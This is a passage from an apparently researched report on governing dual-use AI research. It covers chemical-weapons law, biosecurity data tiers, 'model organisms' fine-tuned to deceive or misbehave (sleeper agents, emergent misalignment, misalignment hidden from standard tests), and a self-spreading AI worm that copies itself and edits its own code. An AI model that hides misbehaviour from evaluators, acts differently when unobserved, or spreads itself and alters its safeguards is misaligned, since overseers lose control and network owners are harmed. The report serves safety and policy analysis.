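The treaty defines chemical weapons by purpose. Any toxic chemical counts, along with the ingredients for making it, unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. The definition does not depend on the treaty's lists of chemicals, so it also covers new poisons, including a molecule that nobody had thought of in 1997, if the maker intends to use them as weapons.

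A file describing a molecule is not a chemical, so a computer-generated design can fall under the Chemical Weapons Convention's ban only through the word "develop", which the treaty does not define. If a government's weapons programme had run MegaSyn as the first step towards a nerve agent, most lawyers would probably call that development. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals ran it to warn an arms-control conference, which looks more like research for protection. Both uses could produce identical files, so a prosecutor would need evidence of intent, which often appears only when somebody orders ingredients.

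Inspections have a similar gap. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, inspects declared stocks and chemical plants, concentrating on listed chemicals above certain quantities. Its inspectors have no routine reason to examine a drug company's server, and it is unclear what they would look for if they did.

### How far a design is from a weapon

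Several scientists thought the paper was too alarmist. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, agreed that the experiment was easy, and thought anyone in the field had long been able to do something similar in a few hours with about $100 of rented computing. But he denied that it brought anybody closer to an attack. No model can reliably predict whether a molecule is practical to make at scale, and some drugs that should work, and may even work in a test tube, fail in clinical trials. A weapon also needs properties other than toxicity. Above all, he saw no demand for new agents, since a state willing to break the treaty already has old ones that work.

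Chris Bassil, a researcher in cancer genomics, made a similar argument in *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions*, published by Asimov Press. A new drug needs raw materials, factories and regulatory approval, which is partly why AI has not yet brought many new cures to pharmacies. Most of these obstacles would also slow down someone trying to make a poison.

The figure of 40,000 is also less frightening than it sounds, because the toxicity scores were only predictions. A program that searches for extreme scores tends to find molecules that were scored wrongly as well as truly toxic ones. Without laboratory tests, nobody knows how many of the new molecules are poisonous. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of AI in cancer research, describes the finding more modestly, as a demonstration of how easily someone can redirect a medical program.

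The sceptics seem mostly right about chemical weapons for now, though the obstacles they describe may not last. According to *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences*, another recent review, special equipment, regulated ingredients and practical skill still limit misuse, but AI models are gradually overcoming these barriers. Von Csefalvay's case against regulation also looks strong for chemistry. Open-source programs similar to MegaSyn were already easy to find in 2022, so requiring a licence for such software would mostly burden honest chemists.

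A virus copies itself, whereas a poisoner must manufacture every dose, so one success in making a dangerous virus could do enormous damage. Many specialists doubt that AI brings such a success any closer. Virologists interviewed for *Virologist Opinions* asked why software should be better than nature at making germs more dangerous. A 2025 report from the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, found no AI tool that could design a completely new virus and called physical production a significant barrier, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*. Scientists have since used AI to design new viruses, as RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) notes, though these infect only bacteria.

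### Restricting the data instead of the model

Controlling who trains a small biological model is difficult because the computation is cheap and much of the software is free. The data are easier to control because producing them takes a laboratory, trained staff and costly equipment. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes restricting a small part of the data before any developer can train on it.

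Their evidence comes from two models whose developers left data on certain viruses out of training. ESM3, a protein model, did noticeably worse on tests about viruses as a result. Evo 2, a genome model, did poorly on tasks about viruses that infect humans. Some of the researchers behind the proposal then fine-tuned Evo 2 on the kind of data its developers had left out, and its predictions about those viruses improved. This supports the proposal because it indicates that the data matter. It also means that leaving them out of an open-weight model achieves little if anyone else can download the data and fine-tune the model on them.

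The five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) classify biological data by how much it might help a model gain dangerous abilities. The name is modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales are otherwise unrelated.

| Level | Data | Condition of access | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All biological data not listed below | None | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access | Access logs, download limits, alerts for unusual activity |
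| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Proof of identity | The same, with hardware keys and watermarked data |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility, for virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of the intended use | The same, inside a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | Traits stronger than in known natural viruses, for families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance | The same, with facial recognition and records of where data came from |

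The vast majority of biological data would stay at BDL-0, with no restrictions. At BDL-3 and BDL-4, researchers would send their programs to a secure computer that holds the data instead of receiving a copy, and a checker would decide which results could leave. Researchers in England already study patients' medical records this way through a service called OpenSAFELY. For AI, the most important safeguard is to keep the weights of any model trained on highly hazardous data inside the secure environment, which would prevent a public release like that of GPT-4chan. However, nobody has yet shown that such environments can handle very large training runs, and they would probably be so expensive that Congress would have to pay for a shared one.

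### Who would classify the data

Congress would set up an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, security, law and ethics, to write the rules. The scientist in charge of a project would propose a level before collecting any data. A committee at the institution or in the region would then review the proposal within a fixed time, and the Board itself would examine the most worrying kinds of experiment. A scientist who disagreed could appeal to an independent body. The rules would apply to everyone, including companies and privately funded laboratories, whereas most American research rules bind only those who take government money.

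The researcher would thus make the first judgement, as the Zurich team did when it changed its plan. The proposal is stricter because a committee would check every decision, but it does not yet give the committee the clear definitions it would need. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise older dual-use policies as too vague because they ask scientists what an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce. Their own definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 use the same two words, and they acknowledge that the Board would have to replace these definitions with exact lists of virus families, data types and quantities.

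The higher levels also assume that a model needs laboratory measurements of what a virus does and cannot predict this from genomes alone, which is scientifically uncertain. Some models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will thrive. If larger models get better at this, the levels would restrict the wrong data, and the authors say they would then have to revise the scheme.

None of this would have affected MegaSyn. Every restricted level concerns viruses, so a collection of chemical data would fall under BDL-0, even if it could help someone make a poison. A chemical version of the levels would be hard to design, because drug developers need toxicity data for almost everything they do.

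### Data already public

The proposal covers only new data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), a shorter version in *Science*, argues that open access has generally served society well and that governments should keep it in almost every field. Restricting existing datasets would also be impractical, because nobody can retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, a co-author, told Axios in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that sensitive data should not go online anonymously "where no one can track who downloads it". A law against using old data would mainly stop honest researchers, who are the most likely to obey it.

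The benefit of the scheme therefore depends on how much a model can already learn from the old data. The scheme would probably help little at BDL-1, since laboratories around the world have been publishing viral genomes for decades. It should help more at the higher levels, where good data are scarce. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on the National Academies' report, notes that high-quality biological datasets are rare outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. If the most dangerous datasets do not exist yet, governments can still decide who will receive them, though every unrestricted publication leaves them slightly less able to do so.

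The proposal would also lift the restrictions during a serious outbreak, so that laboratories everywhere could share data quickly. This is surely right, since delay could lead to many deaths. But the data would stay public after the outbreak ended, and would describe a virus that had just been shown to spread widely among people.

### Careers that reward openness

Even new data may be hard to restrict if scientists benefit from sharing them. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), Stephen Turner describes this problem from his experience on academic promotion committees at the University of Virginia. Those committees reward publications, open code and open weights. It took years to persuade them to value open software, and Turner doubts that they would give similar credit for a tool restricted to approved users. A university group would also have to pay to run the controlled service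 every year.

Turner was objecting to a different plan, by the non-profit NTI, under which developers would control access to biological AI tools according to risk. His objection also applies to data, up to a point. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) describes federal guidance that steers government-funded researchers towards open repositories, with exceptions for sensitive data. A young scientist who published an important dataset under BDL-4 would have fewer users, and so probably fewer citations, than a rival who published openly.

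The objection is strongest against voluntary schemes, which put careful scientists at a disadvantage to careless ones. A law that bound everyone would stop rivals in the same country from gaining an advantage by openly publishing the same kind of data. Scientists who work with patients' records accept such limits, and promotion committees don't expect them to put the records online. Even under a law, scientists would still have a reason to propose too low a level for their own data. The law would also do little if other countries kept their data open, which is why Bloomfield and colleagues consider international agreement essential in the long run.

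### Decisions by governments and funders

According to the Science article, more than 100 researchers endorsed a general appeal against the use of AI for weapons after a conference in 2025. The appeal called for controls on access to data, and a smaller group later worked out the details. Axios wrongly reported in February 2026 that the 100 researchers had endorsed the framework of levels itself. No government or major funder appears to have adopted the levels.

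The American government has chosen to monitor this research instead. On 20 July 2026 it replaced its dual-use policies with a new one, which bans federal funding for experiments that make germs more dangerous. The United States Government (2026) exempted purely computational work from that ban, including models that design new forms of biological agents, unless a country, institution or person on a list of security concerns is involved. The policy does apply once a design leads to a plan to make the agent in a laboratory. A White House office will convene a group to monitor AI in biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this mild approach with the administration's AI plan of July 2025, in which it warned that AI could help malicious people make pathogens. The policy covers only biological agents and toxins of biological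 origin, so it would not stop a company from repeating the MegaSyn experiment.

On 5 November 2026 the White House added controls on turning biological designs into physical material. Laboratories that receive federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from certified suppliers, who check both the customer and the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that these duties fall on suppliers and customers, and not necessarily on the people who develop the models. Adding controls at this stage fits the sceptics' view that the hard part comes after the design. The controls don't cover molecules like MegaSyn's, which contain no DNA.

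Congress had passed no broad law on AI in biology by mid-November. One bill before it would have the government's standards institute help make biological datasets "ready for use" in AI models. That is compatible with restricting the most dangerous data, but it shows that much of the political interest is in making data easier to use. Abroad, the British government has put £100 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab, according to an announcement reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. The lab will work on detecting outbreaks and developing vaccines but will not decide who may use which data. Wellcome, a British foundation that is among the largest private funders of medical research, is still asking scientists and others how to look after research data in the age of AI.

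The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) held its first global conference on AI with Morocco in October 2024. A temporary working group on the subject began work on 1 January 2025 (OPCW, 2025). Its brief included the risks and signs of misuse, and it delivered its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (OPCW, 2026), in March 2026. The group can only advise, so a design on a server will count as a weapon under development only if the member states of the Chemical Weapons Convention agree that it does.

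## Small models trained to misbehave for safety research

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals used its program to look for poisons once, for a conference talk, but some AI safety researchers build badly behaved models regularly. They fine-tune a language model to deceive people, write insecure code or give dangerous advice, and study the result. They call it a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies used in biology experiments. Many of these models are small, and others are larger models that cost little to modify.

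### Why researchers want a faulty model

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) explains model organisms by comparing them to laboratory mice. Medical researchers give mice a disease to test a treatment before they try it on people, and safety researchers can give a model a fault to test a method for removing it before they rely on that method. If the model wasn't known to be faulty, a clean test result is ambiguous, since the method may have worked or there may have been no fault to remove.

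*Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 post by a team at the AI company Anthropic, sets out the argument at length. Misalignment is behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers and users want. The team worried most about a model that behaves well during training so that it can do something else later. The team knew of almost no strong evidence that such models existed, but a model that deceived people well would also pass the tests they gave it. The team therefore proposed starting with models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive.

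In one proposed experiment, researchers instruct a model to tell users that it hates them. They label each conversation as training or deployment, and during training they reward only helpful, harmless and honest answers. Before each answer, the model writes private notes that the researchers can read but do not reward or penalise. After training, they switch the label to deployment and see whether the hostility returns. In later versions they give the model less help, for instance by removing the labels so it has to infer whether it is still in training. The less help a model needs to behave this way, the more likely the behaviour is to appear by accident in a commercial product. If researchers tried hard and could not produce it, that would be reassuring.

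In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues published an experiment on "sleeper agents", models with a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) notes that the behaviour survived safety training.

### Insecure code and malicious answers

The best-known model organism was created by accident, when Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a non-profit in Berkeley, were studying whether models can describe habits they picked up in training. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they fine-tuned GPT-4o and several other models on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the answer contains an undisclosed security flaw.

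The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected. But when the researchers asked it to rate its own alignment out of 100, it answered 40, so they asked it about other subjects. Some of its answers to harmless questions praised the Nazis, recommended electrocution as a cure for boredom or suggested poisoning the user's husband. The 6,000 training examples contained nothing like this. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment and first reported it in February 2025. *Nature* published a version in January 2026.

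*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the measure that most later studies copied. The researchers ask the model a short list of open-ended questions many times, and a second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold is meant to exclude gibberish. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did.

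Two comparisons helped narrow down the cause. Betley's group did not find the effect when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for educational purposes, so the model seemed to respond to the apparent intention behind the code as well as to the code itself. The group also compared its models with jailbroken ones, which had been fine-tuned not to refuse harmful requests. The models trained on insecure code gave malicious answers to innocent questions much more often, yet refused when the researchers asked for a napalm recipe.

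The effect was weaker in GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model, and appeared in GPT-4o mini only when the researchers asked for code. Owain Evans, who leads Truthful AI, took this as a sign that larger models might be more vulnerable. If he had been right, only groups with access to large models could have studied the problem properly.

### The same effect in very small models

Within months, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues, some of them at Imperial College London, had reproduced the effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, such a model takes up about one gigabyte and can run on an ordinary laptop. The researchers replaced the insecure code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. Quanta Magazine reports that their models gave malicious answers 40% of the time and were more coherent than those trained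 on code. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that the effect appeared in the open-weight model families Qwen (Alibaba), Llama (Meta) and Gemma (Google). The rates for Llama and Gemma models trained on the sports advice were below 10%, so the 40% figure is not typical of all three families.

The group also showed how small a change to a model can be enough. It used a method called LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, or adapter. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, the adapted model uses

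W′ = W + s × B × A

where B is a tall, narrow table, A is a short, wide one and s is a fixed scaling factor. The width of B, called the rank, determines how much the adapter can change. For a table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 1 has only 4,096 + 4,096 = 8,192. Turner and colleagues found that a single adapter of rank 1 could produce broad misalignment.

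Others could now repeat the experiment with little compute. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) of the Lahore University of Management Sciences used the original group's datasets to fine-tune three versions of a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. Training on the medical advice took 397 updates of 16 examples each. The three models gave misaligned answers to between 27% and 35% of unrelated prompts.

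Haseeb and Tahir then tried to reduce the misalignment. They looked for the attention heads, components that pass information from earlier words to later ones, that contributed most to it. In each model they replaced the output of the top five heads with that of the same heads in the original Qwen. Misaligned answers from the finance model fell from 50.7% to 12.5%, whereas replacing randomly chosen heads made no improvement. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each, so the percentages are rough estimates. The researchers could not have tried this remedy without a misaligned model whose weights they could alter.

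### What researchers learned in 2026

Domingues and colleagues, at ETH Zürich, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and tested all 104 results for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They measured how far fine-tuning moved a model from its original rate of bad behaviour towards the worst possible one:

shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

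A model that went from 50% to 75%, for example, would have a shift of 0.5.

| Model | Parameters | Average shift | Shift in deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | 0.217 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 0.236 | 0.408 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 billion | 0.220 | 0.587 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 14 billion | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 billion | 0.079 | 0.425 |
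| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 0.197 | 0.334 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 0.306 | 0.446 |

How much the models changed had no clear relationship with their size, contrary to the early suspicion about large models. The two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, changed least. This might mean that developers have become better at preventing the problem, but Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the adapters could not reach an important part of most of its layers. Ministral's high score is also doubtful, because fine-tuning made it worse at ordinary tasks, and some of its bad answers may just be mistakes.

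Other work in 2026 questioned what the usual measure shows. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, reports fine-tuning on harmless data about aesthetic preferences. Of the 918 coherent answers, 5.88% counted as misaligned, more than the 4.01% another group found after training on insecure code. The effect therefore does not require malicious training data, at least at these low rates. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites a possible explanation from Soligo and colleagues, who argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment on a single task.

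OpenAI reported in June 2025 that further fine-tuning could reverse the effect, but later work made this less clear. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first found that a misaligned Qwen model of 14 billion parameters recovered after only 40 examples of good financial advice. But the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared once they made the lengths similar.

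*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports the more worrying finding that standard questions can fail to detect misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they asked it to format its answers as computer code, 25% were misaligned. With only 20% insecure code, the figure was still 22.3%. Training on 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code did not reliably remove the problem. Anyone who downloads such a model and asks it a few ordinary questions may therefore wrongly conclude that it is safe.

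Some model organisms are poor stand-ins for real products because training has damaged them. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 80 published models, each with a hidden rule for answering questions such as whether to buy a car. On a test of conversation, they scored on average about 14% below the model they were made from. One answered "yes" or "no" but gave no reason when asked. A tool that fails to find the hidden rule in such a model might still work on an undamaged one. This weakens the scientific case for carelessly made model organisms, because researchers should not take much risk to build a model they learn little from.

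### Approval, storage and release

Like the MegaSyn experiment, most of these experiments were unreviewed, and there is no sign that they broke a rule. However, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, so the company could have stopped them, and they could not have published the resulting weights. Quanta Magazine's account of the original experiment does not mention whether Truthful AI asked OpenAI beforehand.

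Authors differ in what they release. Dubiński and colleagues published their code. So did Domingues and colleagues, but in the main text of their paper they do not discuss whether anyone approved their 104 fine-tuned models, where they store them or whether they will release them. Wang and colleagues trained a set of medical models with deliberate biases and put all the weights and data on Hugging Face, the website that withdrew GPT-4chan. The models favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for the young and low doses for Asian patients.

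Some papers include a checklist with a question about safeguards for releasing models or data that have a high risk of misuse. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) answered "not applicable" because its authors "have not been and will not be" releasing any such models. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gave the same answer. It published its code but withheld the fine-tuned adapters, and noted that the underlying models had at most 8 billion parameters and gained no new capabilities. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) answered "no", acknowledging that its methods could induce harmful behaviour and that it documented no safeguards for release.

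All three answers may be reasonable, but the researchers decided for themselves whether their models were risky. The question is also only about release, so it doesn't cover how a laboratory stores a dangerous model that it keeps. Researchers answer it when the paper is finished, after the model has been built.

### For and against building them

Publishing these models is the most obvious danger, since nobody can recall the copies. If a developer built a medical chatbot on one of Wang's models without reading the documentation, the chatbot could give patients biased advice.

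In 2023, the Anthropic team concluded that models were not yet capable enough for its proposal to cause serious harm, since even the best ones failed tests of whether they could copy themselves and keep running without human help. It also planned only to fine-tune existing models, which it did not expect to make them much more capable. However, part of its argument assumed that nobody would release the model organisms publicly. Researchers who cite the low risk of this work but publish their models' weights need to justify publication separately.

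The claim about capability also weakens each year. The team wanted to prepare its experiments in advance so that it could rerun them on the next generation of models. That is sensible science, but habits formed on small models may carry over to stronger ones. A group that has always published its adapters for 3-billion-parameter models might do the same for GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that produced working attacks on Firefox, because no step in its routine would prompt it to reconsider. The risk grows if researchers connect a model to tools, as a University of Toronto group did when it built a self-spreading AI program.

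Bad behaviour might also spread through text. *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?*, a forum post, warns that code published online may end up in the training data of later models. This is speculative, since a few published datasets would be a tiny part of a large model's training data. In Dubiński's experiments, though, training on a mixture with only 5% insecure code was enough to leave a fault that appeared under certain conditions.

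Defenders reply that emergent misalignment makes a model misbehave but gives it no new skills, and fine-tuning left all eight of Domingues's models somewhat less coherent. A criminal would find such a model frustrating, because it misbehaves unpredictably and may still refuse a direct request for help with a crime. Removing the safeguards from an ordinary open-weight model would be easier. This seems right for the small models in these studies, so the people most at risk are those who use one without knowing it is misaligned.

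The work also has public value. Companies often fine-tune models on their own data, and before 2025 few had reason to suspect that a narrow dataset could affect unrelated answers. Sara Hooker, who leads a research lab at the AI company Cohere, told Quanta Magazine that the discovery exposed previously unknown weak points in alignment. Betley's group found the problem by accident, and OpenAI published its own investigation four months later.

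Outsiders would have to trust the large companies' reports if no one else could build model organisms. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that widely available models help independent and poorly funded safety researchers, and that concentrating powerful AI in a few hands is dangerous in itself. The Singapore document likewise suggests that outside groups could build model organisms to check companies' safety methods. Dubiński and colleagues did something close to this when they tested inoculation prompting, a method Anthropic has used on its own commercial models. Developers add a note to bad training examples that presents the behaviour as acceptable, so that the model is less likely to misbehave elsewhere. In the experiments, misalignment no longer appeared on the standard tests, but prompts resembling the note could bring it back, even when they meant the opposite.

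These replies justify building model organisms better than they justify publishing the weights. Other scientists need a way to check a result, but researchers could share risky weights on request, as Kilcher did with his bots' conversations. Withholding the weights achieves little if researchers publish the training data and code, because another group can then rebuild the model within hours. For a strong model with a dangerous fault, researchers would have to restrict all three, and outsiders would find the result much harder to verify.

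### The comparison with gain-of-function research

Critics often compare this work to gain-of-function research on viruses. The term broadly means altering an organism to give it new traits or strengthen existing ones. Most such work is harmless, as *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* in The New Atlantis explains, but the public argument concerns experiments that might make a virus more infectious or deadly. *Gain-of-function research is a routine and essential tool in all biology research* (Lakdawala and Lowen, 2023) defends the method and notes that the US National Institutes of Health once suspended some of this research for three years. *On AI, let’s not replicate the gain-of-function failures*, a Washington Examiner column published on 30 August 2026, applied the comparison to AI development in general and accused programmers of building systems without knowing where they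 might lead.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that virologists cannot always predict whether an experiment will make a germ more or less dangerous, so a rule based on their intentions would miss some dangerous experiments. The comparison is close on this point, since Betley's group intended only to make a model that wrote bad code, and a committee that read the plan would probably have seen a harmless study of programming.

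Rules that restrict particular techniques can also miss relevant experiments. By CSET's count, about 21% of the experiments it examined passed a germ repeatedly through cells or animals instead of using gene editing, so restricting gene-editing tools would not have affected them. A ban on malicious training data would likewise miss models that become misaligned after training on harmless preferences.

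The comparison is much weaker on the danger itself. The feared virus experiments increase a germ's ability to do harm, whereas most model organisms have worse intentions, loosely speaking, and the same or weaker abilities. Training a model to break into computers or copy itself would be a closer parallel. A virus can also escape through an unnoticed infection and then multiply without anyone's help, while most language models do nothing until somebody runs them and usually leave the laboratory because a researcher decides to publish them. Unlike a virus, a model can be copied perfectly and without limit, and its spread doesn't die out on its own as an outbreak can. But a million copies of a half-billion-parameter model that recommends dangerous sports would probably do little harm, because few people have any reason to use it.

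Defenders add that a new virus might never exist if nobody made it, while companies are already training powerful models that could become misaligned by accident. The results with harmless data support them by showing that the fault can appear without anyone trying to produce it. This argument applies to studying a fault that might occur anyway, but not to combining that fault with a dangerous skill the model previously lacked.

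The New Atlantis argues that the virus debate was political as well as technical. Virologists treated the risk as a matter for experts, although the public would bear the consequences of a mistake and expected a say. AI researchers who answer their own checklist are in a similar position, and a single serious accident could discredit the harmless majority of their work. A government may eventually go as far as the American policy of July 2026, which bans federal funding for experiments that make germs more dangerous.

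A uniform rule would still be a mistake. CSET argues that risk varies so much among gain-of-function experiments that regulators should concentrate on the most dangerous ones. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of AI in biology, similarly recommends independent review and containment in proportion to the risk, with limits on releasing weights above set thresholds. For model organisms, the threshold should depend on the underlying model's capabilities and tools, because how nasty its answers are is a poor guide to the harm it could cause. Under such a rule, a student could train a tiny model on bad financial advice without asking anyone, while a group training a capable hacking agent to evade its monitors would need outside approval before starting. Virologists can take comparable plans to a biosafety committee, but a group that fine-tunes an open-weight model on rented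 processors generally has to decide for itself whether to go ahead.

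## The University of Toronto's self-spreading AI program

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another without anyone's help. Older worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so defenders can stop them by repairing the flaws they rely on. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026), published on 2 June, described a worm that used a language model to work out a separate attack for each machine. Nicolas Papernot, a professor of computer engineering at the University of Toronto, led the team, which included researchers from Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow. They used an open-weight model from 2025 that runs on a single graphics processor. They did not fine-tune it, so a committee that reviewed only the training of models would have had nothing to examine.

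### Results on an isolated network

The team built an imitation company network of 33 virtual machines, including servers, workstations and small connected devices, and planted at least one known type of weakness in each. In each of 15 runs, they released the worm from one machine and left it alone for seven days. On average, the worm identified 31.3 weaknesses, took control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 machines, or 61.8% of the network.

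Guan and colleagues report that the worm took over 73.8% of the network, and TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* repeats the figure. But 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The 73.8% figure matches 23.1 out of 31.3, so it is probably the share of identified weaknesses that the worm exploited.

The network was also easy to attack. None of the machines had antivirus software or an active firewall, and each could reach all the others. Even so, single attempts often failed. When the model had identified the right weakness, it gained full control in 346 of 785 attempts, and the worm spread mainly because its copies made repeated attempts. It took about five days to reach half the network, whereas in 2017 WannaCry, a conventional worm, hit hundreds of thousands of systems within days.

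The most alarming claim is that such a worm could run on stolen computing power and so cost its owner nothing as it spreads. The 15 runs did not fully test this because the team had only 30 processors, which all the copies shared. In a separate test, the worm set up its own copy of the model on a captured machine in 22 of 32 attempts.

### Containment the researchers designed themselves

The worm ran only inside virtual machines, which are simulated computers that a control program on a physical server creates and supervises. The researchers put every barrier on the server's side, where the worm could not reach it. On several occasions the worm changed its own code after a failed attempt, and it could also have changed a safeguard inside a virtual machine. For the same reason, the researchers checked directly which machines the worm had taken over instead of relying on its logs.

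The first of four barriers was a filter that blocked outgoing traffic by default. The second was a substitute service that supplied only files the team had saved beforehand when the worm looked for software online. A third, on the laboratory's servers, blocked the remaining routes to the internet. The fourth guarded against human error by requiring a separate service to confirm that the worm was inside the test network before the worm could run. Monitoring software checked the barriers continuously and restored any that failed.

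The team reports that these precautions were sufficient, though those of at least one other laboratory that tested agents that year were not. It does not claim that they would contain stronger models. It recommends that other experts review containment plans separately from the scientific results, and that the field set minimum requirements for isolation, monitoring and emergency shutdown. No such requirements existed when the team built its laboratory.

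Forrester's *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* compares the project to the Morris worm of 1988, which its author released onto the early internet, where it spread out of control. An American jury convicted him of computer intrusion in 1990. The conviction may have deterred others, but intrusion laws do not specify how securely a careful researcher should isolate a test network.

### What the team had to do, and what it chose to do

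Guan and colleagues placed their ethics statement before the paper's introduction. They describe precautions at every stage of the work but give few dates.

| Stage | What the team did | Required or chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Left out features that would have hidden the worm or covered its tracks | Chosen |
| Experiments | Isolated the network behind four barriers | Chosen; intrusion laws forbid attacks on other people's machines but set no standard of isolation |
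| Experiments | Told university officials, who could help protect the equipment from thieves | Apparently chosen |
| Storage | Restricted the code, settings and data to the research team, with university oversight | Apparently chosen |
| Before publication | Took advice from several university offices and told several Canadian government bodies about the threat | Apparently chosen |
| Publication | Removed details of the method from the paper | Chosen |
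| Publication | Wrote an ethics statement | Some conferences require one; nobody requires it for a preprint |
| Planned | Release the test network publicly, and the worm's code only to vetted researchers | Chosen; the university was still working out the vetting |

The word "apparently" is needed because the researchers write only that they complied with applicable laws and regulations, without naming any law or university rule that required them to consult anyone. Instead, they found that "new institutional processes had to be designed" for research of this kind.

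University officials knew about the project and helped with it. Because the university, as employer, could have stopped it, the researchers had at least its tacit permission. The team disclosed its results to the government bodies, so they could advise on publication but had no chance to refuse the experiment. Canada's defence research agency was also a partner in one of the grants that paid for the work. A funder can attach conditions, but Guan and colleagues mention none.

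The experiment was therefore unreviewed, like the one with MegaSyn, but Papernot's team looked for outsiders to consult, which the MegaSyn team had not done. A less careful group could legally have skipped most of what the table lists.

### What a security conference asks

The team took the format of its ethics statement from the field's conferences, and cites the USENIX Security Symposium as a typical example. USENIX, the American computing association that runs the symposium, requires every paper to include an appendix on ethics. Authors must list everyone whom the research might affect, including companies and society at large, and describe the possible harms and what they did to reduce them. They must then justify their decision to do the research and, separately, their decision to publish it. USENIX adds in its guidelines that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to do the research.

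Approval from an institutional review board is not enough, because USENIX does not expect such boards to understand computer security. Authors also may not justify their work just by citing an earlier paper on something similar. They are supposed to ask how someone outside the project would judge it. *Can AI Change Your View?*, the Zurich group's draft on its Reddit experiment, would have been hard to reconcile with these rules, which require authors to justify any deception carefully and tell the participants afterwards.

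USENIX now also asks authors to consider ethics earlier in their work. Its 2025 guidelines required authors to consider ethics but not to follow the document precisely. In the 2026 edition, USENIX told them to start "as early as possible", and under the 2027 rules they should address ethical questions "prior to conducting research". But the conference first sees a project when the authors submit a finished paper, and its only power then is to reject the paper. It cannot stop an experiment, and it cannot delay publication because authors may post a preprint during review. A group that never submits a paper has no obligations to the conference.

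However, since 2026 the conference has also required authors to share their code and data when they submit, so that reviewers can check the results. Authors may withhold dangerous material if they explain why, but reviewers can reject the explanation. Under USENIX's *Submission instructions*, the authors must then share the material or the paper will not be accepted. A reviewer who underestimated the danger of a worm could thus make its release a condition of acceptance. Refusing may be harder for a doctoral student who needs the publication than for an established professor.

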